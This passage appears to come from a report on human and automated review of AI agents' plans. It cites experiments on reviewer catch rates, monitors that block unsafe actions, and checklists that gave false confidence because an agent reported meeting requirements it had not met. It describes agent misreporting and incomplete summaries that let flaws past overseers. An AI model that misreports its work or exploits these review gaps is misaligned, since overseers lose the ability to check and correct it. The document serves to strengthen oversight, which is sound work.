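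Reviewers can also take longer and ask questions. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect, so it doesn't show that slower reading would have revealed the others. All participants could question the agent, and most defects still got through. None of the experiments described here compares reviewers who can ask follow-up questions with those who cannot. A question may help when the reviewer already suspects something, but someone who believes the clinic's backup is safe has no reason to ask when the agent will delete it.

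High stakes may make people more careful. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed would not use AI output directly for high-priority work, and several said they checked less when little depended on the result. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who saw more risk in a task trusted its plan less, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). Most participants still trusted the flawed plans, which were for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskiest. But no real money was involved, and participants might have checked more carefully if their own savings had been at risk.

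A second reader would catch some of what the first one misses. If each reader caught 40% of revealed flaws and their misses were independent, together they would catch 64%. In the worked example, that would raise the share of flawed plans stopped from 22.5% to 37%, and the share of sound plans rejected from 5% to nearly 10%. But a second reader of the same summary can't see what it omits either. The two readers' misses are also unlikely to be independent, because some flaws are harder for everyone to see.

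Anthropic's experiment gives an idea of how much the misses of people and software can overlap. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding human review to the automated check therefore raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Automated checks did far better than people in that experiment, and Hossain and colleagues also found them effective. Their monitoring program traced where each file's contents had come from and detected 107 of 120 violations. Blocking suspicious actions cut the number of test runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for another. It also stopped each agent from finishing four legitimate tasks. But both checks examined specific actions shortly before the agent carried them out. A check on a plan would have to predict what each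 step would do, and these results do not show how well software can do that.

### Ways to improve plan review

Summaries for reviewers can link each statement to the steps it describes. Links helped patients find errors in medical summaries, and the linked summary in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues was quicker to use than the full log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a better display of an agent's actions reduced the time eight people needed to answer a question about those actions from 145 to 90 seconds. But people who find information faster do not always catch more errors.

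Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. Participants had the standard record of the agent's actions for every answer, and for half of the answers they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the list and 13 of 24 without it. The list helped them find errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without the list.

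The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside requirements listed as completed contributed to this confidence. They had prepared the list from the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the agent had not. A link in a plan's summary should therefore lead to the text of the step, and the reviewer should have to judge whether the step meets the requirement.

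Links also don't help reviewers catch a flaw that the summary leaves out. An organization can address this by listing the facts that every summary must contain, such as what the agent will delete, what it will send to outsiders, how much it may spend and what it assumes. The reviewer then has a place to look for each one. In the worked example, a list that raised completeness from 50% to 90% would increase the share of flawed plans stopped from 22.5% to 37%.

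*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes something similar with full plans. Developers of an AI research system revised its planning instructions and checklist, then had it write new plans for reproducing 40 research papers. The share of first drafts with all the required elements rose from 37.5% to 95%, and the number that left out a required mechanism with no note of the omission fell from four to zero. The developers had used earlier failures on the same 40 papers to guide the revision, so the improvement may be smaller on new material.

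It is less certain that such lists help reviewers. In an earlier exploratory study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people identified 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, compared with 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. However, each display came with different questions, and the catch rate did not improve in the later experiment. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that it is better for reviewers to work out the assumptions themselves. A list can also reassure people about everything it omits, so a list for the clinic's plan would need to cover the order of deletions and checks as well as whether the plan includes a backup.

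Spot checks, in which someone reads a random sample of plans in full, directly stop only a few more flawed plans. If a full reading catches 80% of flaws and reviewers read one in ten plans in full, the share of flawed plans stopped rises from 22.5% to about 28%. Spot checks are mainly useful for estimating how complete the summaries are. A checker can record whether each required fact in the plan also appears in the summary, so sound plans provide information as well as flawed ones. Small samples leave these estimates uncertain. If 30 checks of one kind of fact find no omissions, the true omission rate could still be nearly 10%.

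Even a careful checker will miss some omissions. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the full record open found only about half of them. It would therefore help to have two people check some of the same plans separately and compare what they find.

An organization can test its reviewers by inserting plans with known flaws into their normal work. Some flaws should be visible in the summary, to measure how well reviewers judge what they read, and others should appear only in the full plan, to measure whether reviewers open it. The test should also include sound plans with surprising steps, to measure false alarms. Approving a test plan must not trigger any real action. Anthropic ensured this in its experiment by changing only the text that testers saw.

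Estimating a catch rate of 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 seeded flaws. A reviewer who got one every working day would need more than four months, so measuring a team is more practical than measuring an individual. Seeding flaws this often would make them more common than in ordinary work and probably keep reviewers more alert, so the measured rate could be too high.

Showing reviewers how their past decisions turned out might help them improve. In the programming experiment, people resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of this gain, because there was no comparison group that didn't see its results. Any increase in vigilance may also be brief. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task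 with correct code came in between.
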